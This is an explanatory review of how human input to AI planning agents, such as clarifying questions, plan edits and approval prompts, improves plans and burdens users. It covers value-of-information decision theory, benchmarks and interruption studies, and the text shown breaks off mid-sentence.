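# Human input to AI planning agents: when it improves the plan and when the burden outweighs the gain

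## What human input to a planning agent is and how its costs are measured

A planning agent is an AI system that works out a sequence of steps towards a goal and can carry them out, for instance by booking a trip, changing a program or moving a robot arm. Most recent planning agents are large language models with access to tools such as a web browser. People can give input before and during the work by answering questions, correcting a draft plan, showing the agent how to do something, or allowing or refusing single actions. This input can prevent a plan from failing, but it takes up the person's time, and a person who is tired or inattentive may make the plan worse. Researchers in human factors, robotics and language modelling have studied when human input is worth the burden, but they often use different measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

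*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the role of human input with a request for a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah on a budget of $1,400. Before it can search, the agent needs a specification, which is a written set of conditions, based on the user's request, that a plan must meet. This specification has three conditions: the restaurants list at most two cuisines on average, the lodging has a rating of at least 3.0, and the total cost stays within the budget. Only three of the 23 available restaurants list two cuisines or fewer, and two of those charge the couple more than $100 a meal. But this traveller cares a lot about the price of meals and very little about the number of cuisines. A language model that searched under the three conditions delivered no plan.

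The traveller could correct this at several points. The agent could ask about restaurants before it plans anything, or show a draft itinerary and wait for a reaction. The traveller could also edit the draft. Once booking starts, a hotel may be full, and the agent then has to ask about a substitute. At the end, the agent can hand over the browser for the traveller to enter the card details, or wait for approval before it pays.

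The kind of input an agent seeks matters. The traveller in this case is a simulated user, a program with hidden preferences that answers the agent in place of a person. In one run the agent used all ten of its allowed questions to ask about preferences and changed nothing in the specification. Asked about cuisines, the traveller replied with a general preference for "places with a lower variety of cuisines". The answer was true but didn't help, because the agent needed to know what the traveller would give up for a cheaper dinner, and the rules of that run did not allow it to ask. In another run the agent showed an itinerary whose restaurants listed three cuisines on average, and the traveller accepted it.

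Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues imagine a cruder misunderstanding in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, in which an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with layovers and a resort far from the meeting. The agent could probably have avoided this by asking the user what the trip was for.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write the agent's behaviour as a policy π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ). At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ based on the outside information sₜ, which includes whatever the user has typed, and its own accumulated record hₜ. In this notation, a question to the user is one more possible action, like a web search, and the reply arrives as part of the next state. The notation omits the attention the question takes from the user, a burden that decision theorists weigh against the expected value of the answer.

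### Forms of input

A clarifying question is one the agent asks the user about what they want or what the facts are. The answer fills a gap the agent has noticed and may take only seconds to write. But the agent chooses the topic, so any gap it has overlooked stays open. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel agents, has rules meant to limit questions to the cases that need them. The agent should ask if a new firm requirement contradicts an earlier one and the user hasn't said which takes priority, or if the user wants to change a meal or a hotel but hasn't said which one. If the request is complete, the agent should return a plan immediately.

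A recommendation is a person's suggestion of a step or option. It can give the agent knowledge that it never looked for. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a laptop charger. The agent reasonably plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. The agent may or may not follow a recommendation, and the person has to know something about the task and think to mention it.

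Editing the plan is more exact because the person deletes, adds or rewrites steps directly, which leaves the agent little to interpret. But the person must first read and understand the plan. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web and write code, therefore presents its plans as lists of steps in ordinary language. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan written as a Python program would allow more flexible behaviour but would be harder for users to follow.

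In a demonstration, a person performs all or part of a task so that the agent can learn from the example. Demonstrations suit skills that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip a cup, but they take as much effort as doing the job. In a takeover, which robotics papers often call an "intervention", a person controls the robot or agent directly for a while, mainly to get past an obstacle. This can look like a demonstration, but the agent may or may not learn from it. Users of Magentic-UI can take over the agent's browser to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus or to get through a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep programs out. Each takeover involves two context switches, in which control or attention passes from machine to person and then back, and each switch takes time.

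An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The reply is only a yes or no, so a refusal doesn't indicate what the agent should do instead. Checking whether the action is safe takes more effort than answering the prompt, and users can approve without checking, so an approval may not reflect a judgment that the action is safe. Magentic-UI limits the number of prompts by sorting actions in advance. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a separate language model determines whether to ask in doubtful cases such as clicking a button.

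### Before or during execution, in the loop or on it

Co-planning means that a person and an agent draft and revise a plan together, before or during its execution. Co-planning before execution moves the person's effort to the start. Mozannar and colleagues favor this because an agent may run for anything from a few minutes to several hours, so a misunderstanding takes much less effort to clear up before it starts. But early input can't anticipate every problem, such as a product being sold out, so the agent sometimes has to interrupt the person during execution. The designers of Magentic-UI instructed its lead agent to interrupt only after the other agents had tried and failed. They chose this rule by experimenting informally with the system, because they had no data on when best to interrupt a user.

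Whatever its timing, human input also varies in how much the agent's work depends on it. With a human in the loop, the agent's work waits for a person's input or changes because of it. A person on the loop watches while the work goes ahead and may step in. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues tried both arrangements at the University of Nottingham in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, using a game in which players on campus rescued virtual targets from a radioactive cloud and a planning agent assigned them tasks in pairs. In the on-the-loop trial, the agent sent assignments straight to the players, and the human headquarters could only comment by text message. The players carried out only five of the 16 instructions headquarters sent them, so its power to step in was rather weak in practice. In the in-the-loop trial, no assignment went out until headquarters had approved or changed it.

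*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a finer division, into five roles for the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning, edits the agent's work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences by message while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission for certain risky actions, and an observer just monitors. Feng and colleagues argue that the developer can choose the user's role separately from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent can stop and consult its user before each step.

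### A short history

Researchers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Later work on mixed-initiative planning dropped the fixed level. Fischer and colleagues describe the person and the software as each contributing what they are good at, with a lead that can pass between them as the problem unfolds. Classical planning programs took their goals in formal languages, which are precise but unnatural for most people to write. Language models accept ordinary sentences, but these can be ambiguous, so checking what the user meant became a separate step. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that reads many web pages and writes a report, asks clarifying questions first, while Google's agent of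 the same name, which dates from December 2024, proposes a research plan for the user to revise. GitHub Copilot Workspace, for programming, and Cocoa, for scientific research, offered plans that users could edit directly. In *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate a computer's screen, the user approves a version of the plan, which the system locks for execution and the user can revise later. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a plan mode for spreadsheet agents that its designers tested with 24 people before a version went into Microsoft Excel.

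### Measuring the plan

Studies of human input measure the quality of the plan or outcome, the attention the input requires, errors by both the human and the agent, and trust. They can measure quality by counting how often the agent finishes the task or how often the user accepts the result. Neither count shows whether a failure came from the specification or from the search that followed, so Zhang and colleagues also score the specification itself by precision and recall.

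Precision is the share of the plans fitting the specification that the user would accept. Recall is the share of the plans the user would accept that fit the specification. On the Savannah trip, the traveller would accept 51,915 of the 7,402,780 possible plans. Twenty plans fit the original three conditions, and the traveller would accept seven of them. Precision is therefore 7/20, or 35%. Recall is 7/51,915, or about 0.01%, so the conditions excluded almost all the plans the traveller would have accepted. The table compares this specification with two others. The last column is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

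| Specification | Plans that fit | Acceptable among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three conditions | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Same, but up to six cuisines if meals average $56 or less | 2,680 | about 2,170 | 81% | 4% | 8% |
| No conditions | 7,402,780 | 51,915 | 0.7% | 100% | 1.4% |

Dropping every condition brings recall to 100%, but it is a bad idea because it leaves the language model with nothing to guide its choice. The model picked a room rated 1.0, which this traveller would refuse at any price. The figures in the table are unweighted counts. Zhang and colleagues' scores give more weight to plans the user would clearly love or hate than to borderline ones, and on that scale the original specification has a precision of 58%.

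### Measuring the person

Time and the number of questions are the usual measures of attention, since a computer can log both, but they are crude. Confirming a date and comparing two full itineraries each count as one reply, and the time spent answering a question may understate how much it disrupts other work. The term burden covers all the time, effort, interruption and frustration that giving input involves for the person.

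Researchers ask people about the parts of the burden that logs don't record. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which according to NASA began as a paper form by Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Hart's later survey, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), drew on 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. People fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the procedure. The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. The person first goes through all 15 pairs of scales, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload, and then rates each scale from 0 to 100. On the performance scale,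 a high number means poor performance. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, and the score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the ratings, known as the "raw" version.

Suppose someone spends an afternoon answering approval prompts and then gives 20 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 30 for time pressure, 25 for effort, 20 for performance and 80 for frustration. The raw score is 30, which looks mild. If they pick frustration in all five of its pairs, time pressure in four, effort in three, mental demand in two and performance in one, the weighted score is about 44. Neither total shows that frustration was the main problem, and critics of the questionnaire have pointed out this weakness. The choice of version can also matter in real data. Among seven people who completed the full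 procedure for Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, the same ratings averaged 52 without weights and 65 with them, although seven people are too few to establish how common such a gap is.

Measuring the costs of human input means counting both the agent's errors and the person's. An agent can misread the goal, take a wrong step or ask a needless question. Answer accuracy is the probability that a person's answer is correct or reflects what the person wants, and it is often well below 100%. In the Nottingham trials, human corrections sometimes helped and sometimes made things worse. In one case the agent was about to pull two players off a task because they had not both pressed "accept", and headquarters noticed and kept them on it. In another, a headquarters player called the agent's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four assignments with targets close to the cloud. Two players "died" in the game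 and only one of the three new tasks succeeded. Fischer and colleagues also saw headquarters approve some assignments quickly and without discussion, which broke up teams for no good reason. How often people correct an agent is therefore a poor measure of whether they improve its plans.

Trust is the hardest of the four to interpret, because more of it is not always better. The useful notion is calibrated trust, which means trusting plans and results that are right and distrusting those that are wrong. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 plans right. A user who approves every plan decides correctly 80 times but catches none of the 20 bad plans, while a user who refuses every plan catches all 20 but rejects the 80 good ones. A study has to report separately how people treated good plans and bad plans to distinguish either user from a careful one, and a questionnaire about how much people trust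 the agent can't show this. Mozannar and colleagues cite many experiments in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, which they attribute to people relying on the AI too much or too little.

### How one measure can hide another

The Nottingham trials show that a single measure can mislead. Players completed 21 of 51 assignments (about 42%) in the first trial, with headquarters on the loop, and 28 of 39 (72%) in the second, with headquarters in the loop. The difference was large and statistically significant. But the goal of the game was to rescue targets, and the rescue rates were about the same, at 70% in the loop and 71.8% on the loop. The in-the-loop arrangement also required one headquarters player to run a separate screen for approving and editing assignments. Fischer and colleagues warn that the interface changed between the trials and that different people took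 part, so even the gap in completed assignments may not be due to the approval step.

Burden can also be overlooked. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that drafts routine emails and asks about tone, length and recipients each time, even though the user has long since made these preferences clear. Its drafts might well score better than those of an agent that never asks, but the user might still prefer to write the emails alone. Counting only the questions is the opposite mistake, because an agent that asks none seems to impose little burden until somebody has to cancel the resort booking. A study that ends when the user accepts the plan counts all the effort of co-planning but misses the later interruptions it may have prevented.

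## Decision theory: when a question is worth asking

A question to the user is worth asking if the likely improvement to the plan outweighs the burden of asking. Decision theorists formalize this with the value of information, which is the outcome an agent can expect if it hears the answer before choosing, minus the outcome it can expect if it chooses straight away. Subtracting the burden of asking gives the net value, and the agent should ask only if that is above zero. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace the idea to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and by Howard in 1966.

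Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it out for language-model agents. The agent holds a belief b, which is a probability for each thing the user might want, and V(b) is the expected outcome of the best action under that belief. Each possible answer y has a probability p(y) and would change the belief to b_y. If the question costs c, then

net value = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c.

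The sum averages over the answers the agent might get, because it doesn't know the answer yet. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) used the same kind of average to rank clarifying questions about written posts by how much more complete the likely answers would make each post.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove. The traveller's ten answers about the Savannah trip added nothing to the plan, because the agent left its specification unchanged. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an agent that picks the best action after each answer does at least as well on average as it would have without asking, because it can always keep its original choice. But the proof assumes that the agent knows how likely the person is to give each answer, and therefore how far to trust it.

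### Horvitz's thresholds

The use of this reasoning in interactive agents goes back to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for software that shares work with its user. One is to resolve important uncertainties by asking, while considering "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. LookOut estimated from each email the user opened the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing.

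A utility is a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is. Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if the user doesn't. The utilities in this table are illustrative and not LookOut's own.

| Option | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking would never be the best option if the agent knew whether the user wanted to schedule, but it avoids the worst outcomes, so it suits an agent that is unsure. If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the expected utility is 0.2 + 0.8p for opening the calendar, 0.7 + 0.2p for asking and 1 − 0.6p for doing nothing. The agent should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.375, ask when p is between 0.375 and about 0.83, and open the calendar when p is higher.

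The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted interruption does more harm to someone who is concentrating on other work. If that harm lowers the utility of an unwanted calendar to 0 and of an unwanted question to 0.5, the agent shouldn't ask until p reaches 0.5. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which is a reason to act at a lower probability. Horvitz also recorded how long several users read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

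### A worked example with unreliable answers

Users presumably know whether they want their calendar open. They answer other questions less reliably, and the value of asking then depends on how accurate their answers are. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two plans the user wants. If the right plan is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, acting without asking is worth 70 on average.

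The person answers correctly with probability q, whichever plan is right. If the answer confirms the plan the agent already favours, the agent keeps it. If the answer points to the other plan, either the agent favoured the wrong plan and the person answered correctly (probability 0.3q), or the agent was right and the person made a mistake (probability 0.7(1 − q)). Switching makes sense only if 0.3q is larger, which happens when q exceeds 0.7. Above that point, the agent should follow every answer, and it gains (q − 0.7) × 100 on average. Below it, the agent should keep to its own choice whatever the person says, so the answer adds nothing. An answer with 95% accuracy is therefore worth 25, while one with 60% accuracy is worth nothing.

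Now suppose the agent faces ten such choices and each question subtracts 5 from the payoff. The person's accuracy starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.05 with each question, though real attention is likely to decline much less evenly. The table compares an agent that discounts poor answers with one that follows every answer.

| Question | Answer accuracy | Effect of obeying the answer | Running total, poor answers discounted | Running total, all answers obeyed |
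|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +25 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | +20 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | +15 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | +5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 7 | 0.65 | −5 | 40 | 35 |
| 8 | 0.60 | −10 | 35 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.55 | −15 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −20 | 25 | −25 |

The running total peaks at 50 after four questions. The fifth question leaves it unchanged, and every later one lowers it. After ten questions the total is 25 if the agent discounts poor answers, because each of the last five questions subtracts 5 without improving the choice. If the agent follows every answer, the total is −25, which is worse than never asking. By then the person's answers are no more accurate than a coin toss, and the agent is giving up a choice that had a 70% chance of being right.

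Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder kind of inattention. Their simulated user brushed off about a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." Their agent, REVOIR, uses the value of information to choose between asking and acting. Its model of the user didn't include such replies, but it still scored higher than the other methods when its first answer to the user was final. A dismissal only wastes a question, though. The simulated user never confidently named the wrong plan, as a tired person might, which can also mislead the agent.

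### Where a question is worth most

The example gives a general rule for choices between two plans. If the agent chooses the right plan with probability p without asking and q after asking, the right plan is worth S more than the wrong one, and the burden of asking is c, measured in the same units as S, then asking is worthwhile when q is greater than p + c/S.

Input is therefore worth most where the person knows something the agent can't find out, such as a preference or a private fact. Only the traveller knows whether a colleague will share the hotel room, so the agent's guess may be no better than 50%, while the traveller's answer is almost certain to be right. Input is worth least where the agent is already more likely to be right. An agent that is 95% sure which of two connections arrives first shouldn't defer to even a well-informed traveller who gets such questions right 80% of the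 time, because the agent knows more about that particular question.

When the stakes are higher, a question can be worth asking even if the answer is less accurate. If a question costs 5, the user's answer needs an accuracy of 0.75 at a stake of 100, but only 0.705 at a stake of 1,000. At a stake of 10, no answer is accurate enough. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with two guessing games that had the same cost per question. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, while diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. In the disease game, their value-of-information agent kept asking questions for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. For agents that always asked a set number of questions, the score net of costs rose and then fell as that number increased. This resembles the worked example, except that the fall came from the cost of the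 questions instead of a tiring user.

Many agents instead ask whichever question most reduces their uncertainty, even if the answer wouldn't change the plan. Learning the purpose of a trip may rule out half of what the user could want, but it doesn't help the agent choose a hotel if the same one suits every remaining possibility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film versions. Using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions. A version that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty asked as many as nine and never scored above 0.54. The scores are close, so REVOIR's main benefit was that it asked the user fewer questions.

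### SAGE-Agent: a charge for repetition

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the value of information to tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to send a text or book a flight. In its example, the user wants to call "Alex from work" and text Maya. An agent that relies only on the wording asks which Alex the user means, although only one of the two Alexes has a work number. It then texts Maya's default number, which is her work phone, without asking.

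SAGE-Agent lists the candidate commands and gives each a certainty based on its parameters, which are the blanks the agent has to fill in. A blank that the user has specified counts as 1, a blank with n possible values counts as 1/n, and the agent multiplies these together to get the certainty. Maya has two numbers, so each candidate has a certainty of 0.5. A question divides the candidates into groups, one for each answer. To calculate the question's value, the agent adds up the highest certainty in each group, then subtracts the highest certainty before asking. Here, that is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

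The agent subtracts 0.5 from this value for every earlier question about the same blank. It stops asking when the best score is less than a tenth of the highest certainty, which is 0.05 here. The first question about Maya's number scores 0.5, so the agent asks it. If the user replies "whichever", asking again would score 0, so the agent picks a number and sends the text.

Suri and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and a simulated user. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of the tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competing method got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions, and a plain agent that could ask questions got 42.9% right with 2.68. The relative gain they report, 7–39%, is about 4 to 17 percentage points. The penalty for repetition cut the number of questions by 18–27% compared with no penalty, while accuracy measures changed by less than 3%, so most of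 the questions it removed were probably useless. But SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request had nothing missing.

The penalty doesn't measure the burden on the user, because an agent can ask about ten different blanks without incurring it. SAGE-Agent would therefore ask a tired user the tenth question as readily as the first. The formula also assumes that every answer is correct and that every wrong command is equally bad, so a wrong flight counts the same as a wrong volume setting.

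### One question at a time or a whole series

Considering one question at a time can lead an agent to ask too few questions. Suppose an agent is booking taxis for two colleagues, each equally likely to land at either of two airports. They need one taxi if they land at the same airport and two if they don't. Each colleague knows only their own airport. The right booking is worth 100, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question asked subtracts 5. Asking one colleague leaves the chance of booking correctly at 50%, so neither question is worth asking alone. An agent that looks one question ahead will therefore guess, which is worth 50 on average. Asking both colleagues guarantees the right booking and is worth 90.

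The standard framework for planning a series of decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the observations the agent may receive, the probability of each observation in each state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief about the state and updates it after each observation. In the version that Suri and colleagues use, the hidden state is the command the user has in mind. The actions are to ask a question or execute a command, the observations are the user's replies, and the reward is 1 for the right command minus a penalty for the questions.

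Solving a POMDP means finding the best action for every belief, accounting for all later steps. This is impossible in practice for requests in ordinary language, because a request can have too many possible meanings. SAGE-Agent, REVOIR and the agent of Dong and colleagues look just one question ahead.

Looking further ahead would matter more with people who tire, because each question then makes later answers worse. If the last of the ten choices in the earlier example were worth 300, an agent that decides one question at a time would ask the first four questions and gain 50. The person's accuracy would then be down to 0.75, so asking about the last choice would add only 10, for a total of 60. An agent that plans ahead would ask only one or two early questions, so that the person is less tired when asked about the last choice, and would gain 75 in total.

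Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out a simpler case in detail. A small language model writes an answer step by step and can hand the task to a stronger model at any point. The helper is a model and not a person, and the theory assumes that its accuracy stays the same however often the small model calls on it. The small model keeps an estimate B of the probability that its own finished answer will be right. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the helper is right with probability q. With n steps left, handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L, while finishing alone costs nκ + (1 − B)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

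B < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

Apart from the last term, this is the worked example's rule that getting help is worthwhile if the helper's chance of being right exceeds yours by more than the cost divided by the stake.

But this rule compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option to work a little longer and then decide. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the final step, comparing the cost of handing over with the expected cost of continuing. The best policy is also a threshold on B at each step. A model that is more confident now will probably be more confident later, so the expected cost of continuing falls as B rises, while the cost of handing over stays the same. The proof assumes that, for a given outcome, the signs of success or failure at each step are independent. Shaikh acknowledges that this isn't true of real text.

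In a simulation, the simple rule hands over far more tasks than the best policy. The small model is right 60% of the time and the helper 90%. Each task has 40 steps, and the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each step. The simple rule starts with a threshold of 0.828, so the small model hands over 62% of the tasks at the first step. The best policy's threshold starts at only 0.02 and rises to 0.08. It stays low because another step adds little penalty and brings new evidence. At the final step, when no more evidence can arrive, it jumps to 0.75. Overall, the best policy hands over 40% of the tasks, compared with 68% for the simple rule. It is also right more often (96.0% against 93.4%) and uses less computing.

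Waiting to ask is less attractive when the agent's work depends on the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that clarifications tend to lose value as the work proceeds, because by then the agent has committed to an approach.

Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold instead of the best policy. The stronger model solved 80.9% of the tasks overall, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed. The q in the formula should therefore be the helper's accuracy on the tasks it receives, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. This may also apply to people if they struggle with the same problems as the agent, though it is less of a concern when the questions are about their own preferences.

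### Putting a price on attention

All these formulas subtract the burden of a question from the value of a plan, so the two must be in the same units. A burden of 5, when the right plan is worth 100, means the user would accept a five-percentage-point lower chance of getting the right plan to avoid one question. Few people could give such a number, and workload questionnaires don't measure it.

Researchers therefore pick a convenient measure. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, and say modelling mental effort accurately is still an open problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count words. In one setting, they assign no penalty to a message if the user has to read no more than 100 words or write no more than 50, so a string of short questions adds no penalty. In their household planning test, they set the penalty at 0.0005 per question because the methods they were comparing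 didn't take it into account. None of these measures includes the interruption of other work.

Horvitz offered a way around the problem by letting LookOut's users set the thresholds themselves. These thresholds imply how burdensome users find a question. If a user tells an agent to ask whenever it is less than 85% sure, and the user's answers are 95% accurate, then asking at the threshold raises the chance of being right by 10 percentage points. At a stake of 100, the user is in effect treating the burden of a question as equal to a loss of 10.

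A rough estimate of the burden of each question may be good enough. In the ten-choice example, doubling the burden from 5 to 10 reduces the best number of questions only from four to three. An agent that ignored the burden but knew how accurate the answers were would ask five questions and still end with 50. An agent that knew the burden but believed the person's accuracy stayed at 0.95 would ask all ten, obey every answer and end with −25. Misjudging the person's accuracy does more harm here than misjudging the burden, partly because accuracy falls so quickly in the example.

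Sometimes the agent can avoid a question by acting and letting the user correct the result. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections under the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections. Its answer quality stayed about the same. This works for a factual answer or a draft, but correcting a non-refundable booking is much more expensive.

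### When the agent misjudges itself

The agent also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the agent in the worked example is right 70% of the time but estimates 90%. It puts the net value of the first question at 0, when the true value is 20, and undervalues every later question in the same way, so it asks nothing and misses the whole gain of 50. If it instead estimates only 50%, it overvalues the questions, asks eight, follows every answer and ends with 20.

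In practice, agents can be severely overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their chances of completing tasks, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If an answer would guarantee success on a task worth 100, such an agent would value the answer at 23, when it is worth 78.

Shaikh proves that, under the simple rule, the expected loss from misjudgment is at most the stake L times the average gap between the model's estimate of its chances and the true probability given the same evidence. An error does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The threshold then lies between the estimate and the true probability, so the true probability is at least as close to the threshold as to the estimate. With a stake of 100 and an average gap of 0.1, the loss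 is at most 10 per decision. Shaikh concludes that improving these estimates matters more than refining the rule for asking.

Confident mistakes are the hardest to deal with. Shaikh altered the simulation so that some of the small model's failures looked like successes. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks the small model handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although it needed more help.

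Agents can also overvalue questions. Dong and colleagues' agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat the best alternative when the penalty per question was 0.05 or less. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would on average do at least as well as one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that their models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the disease game had the higher stakes.

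More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort above the low setting, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Training looks more promising. Suri and colleagues rewarded a small model for acting when it was certain and asking when it was not. Its accuracy at choosing whether to ask, act, decline or answer directly rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after training with an ordinary reward. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the final outcomes of tasks can make even a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a coding system of several agents that already asks little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. These methods help an agent estimate its own chance of success,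 but the formulas also require the accuracy of the person's answers, which researchers can measure only by studying people.

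## Studies of human attention: interruption, monitoring and combined performance

Horvitz set his thresholds on the assumption that an unwanted question does more harm to someone who is concentrating on other work. Experiments in the following decade measured how much more by interrupting people's work on one computer task with another task. These experiments predate language-model agents, but human attention has presumably changed much less than software has.

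### The timing of interruptions

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of a poorly defined step. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised news clips and searched for publications. In most trials, a pop-up filled the screen at a predicted best, predicted worst or random moment, and the students had to pick a title for a news story.

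Annoyance differed by 56% between the best and worst moments to interrupt. The paper describes this both as a rise from the best and as a fall from the worst, and the same figure can't be right for both. Frustration was 49% higher at the worst moments, but the timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took. With the news clips, the worst moment came while the clip was playing and the pop-up covered it, so some of the annoyance may have come from missing part of the clip.

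Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, found that the timing of an interruption affected how quickly people resumed their task. They chose the moments by estimating mental workload from pupil size, since pupils widen with mental effort. Twelve people took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume after interruptions at the best moments, 5.66 seconds at random ones and 6.69 seconds at the worst. The difference between the best and worst moments is proportionally large, but it adds up to less than five minutes over 60 interruptions. Annoyance was also lowest at the best moments, though with so few people the differences from the other moments were not statistically significant.

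One of the tasks, planning a route, shows why the middle of a step is a bad time to interrupt. People pointed at a section of a map to see its distance and fare, memorised both and typed them into a table. The figures vanished when the cursor moved away, so an interruption before typing could make people forget them and have to return to the map. Once both tables were complete, everything needed to choose a route was on the screen, so an interruption would disrupt little. Bailey and Iqbal (2008), in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, tracked the pupils of 24 people during tasks like this. Workload dipped at the breaks between steps, and the dips tended to be deeper after larger parts of the task. The usual explanation is that finishing a step frees attention that people haven't yet committed to the next. A traveller who has just booked the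 flights can therefore take a question about hotels more easily than one who is holding two fares in mind.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006), gave 50 people the same extra tasks and varied only the timing. Half received the tasks in the middle of short jobs, such as adding numbers or filling in a form, and half received them between jobs. People interrupted in the middle took 3–27% longer, made twice as many errors and reported 31–106% more annoyance. But the jobs lasted only about 30 seconds, so the next break always came soon. A planning agent may have to wait much longer for a user who is busy writing a report, and if it can't continue without an answer, the plan will be delayed.

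Software can find such breaks without an eye tracker. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, built statistical models that detected breaks reasonably well in unfamiliar tasks. Holding notifications until a break reduced both frustration and the time people took to react.

### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions can appear harmless or even helpful if only time is measured. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, answered emails as the human resources manager of a fictional company. In two of three sessions, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with questions about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people finished 12 emails in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote slightly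 less.

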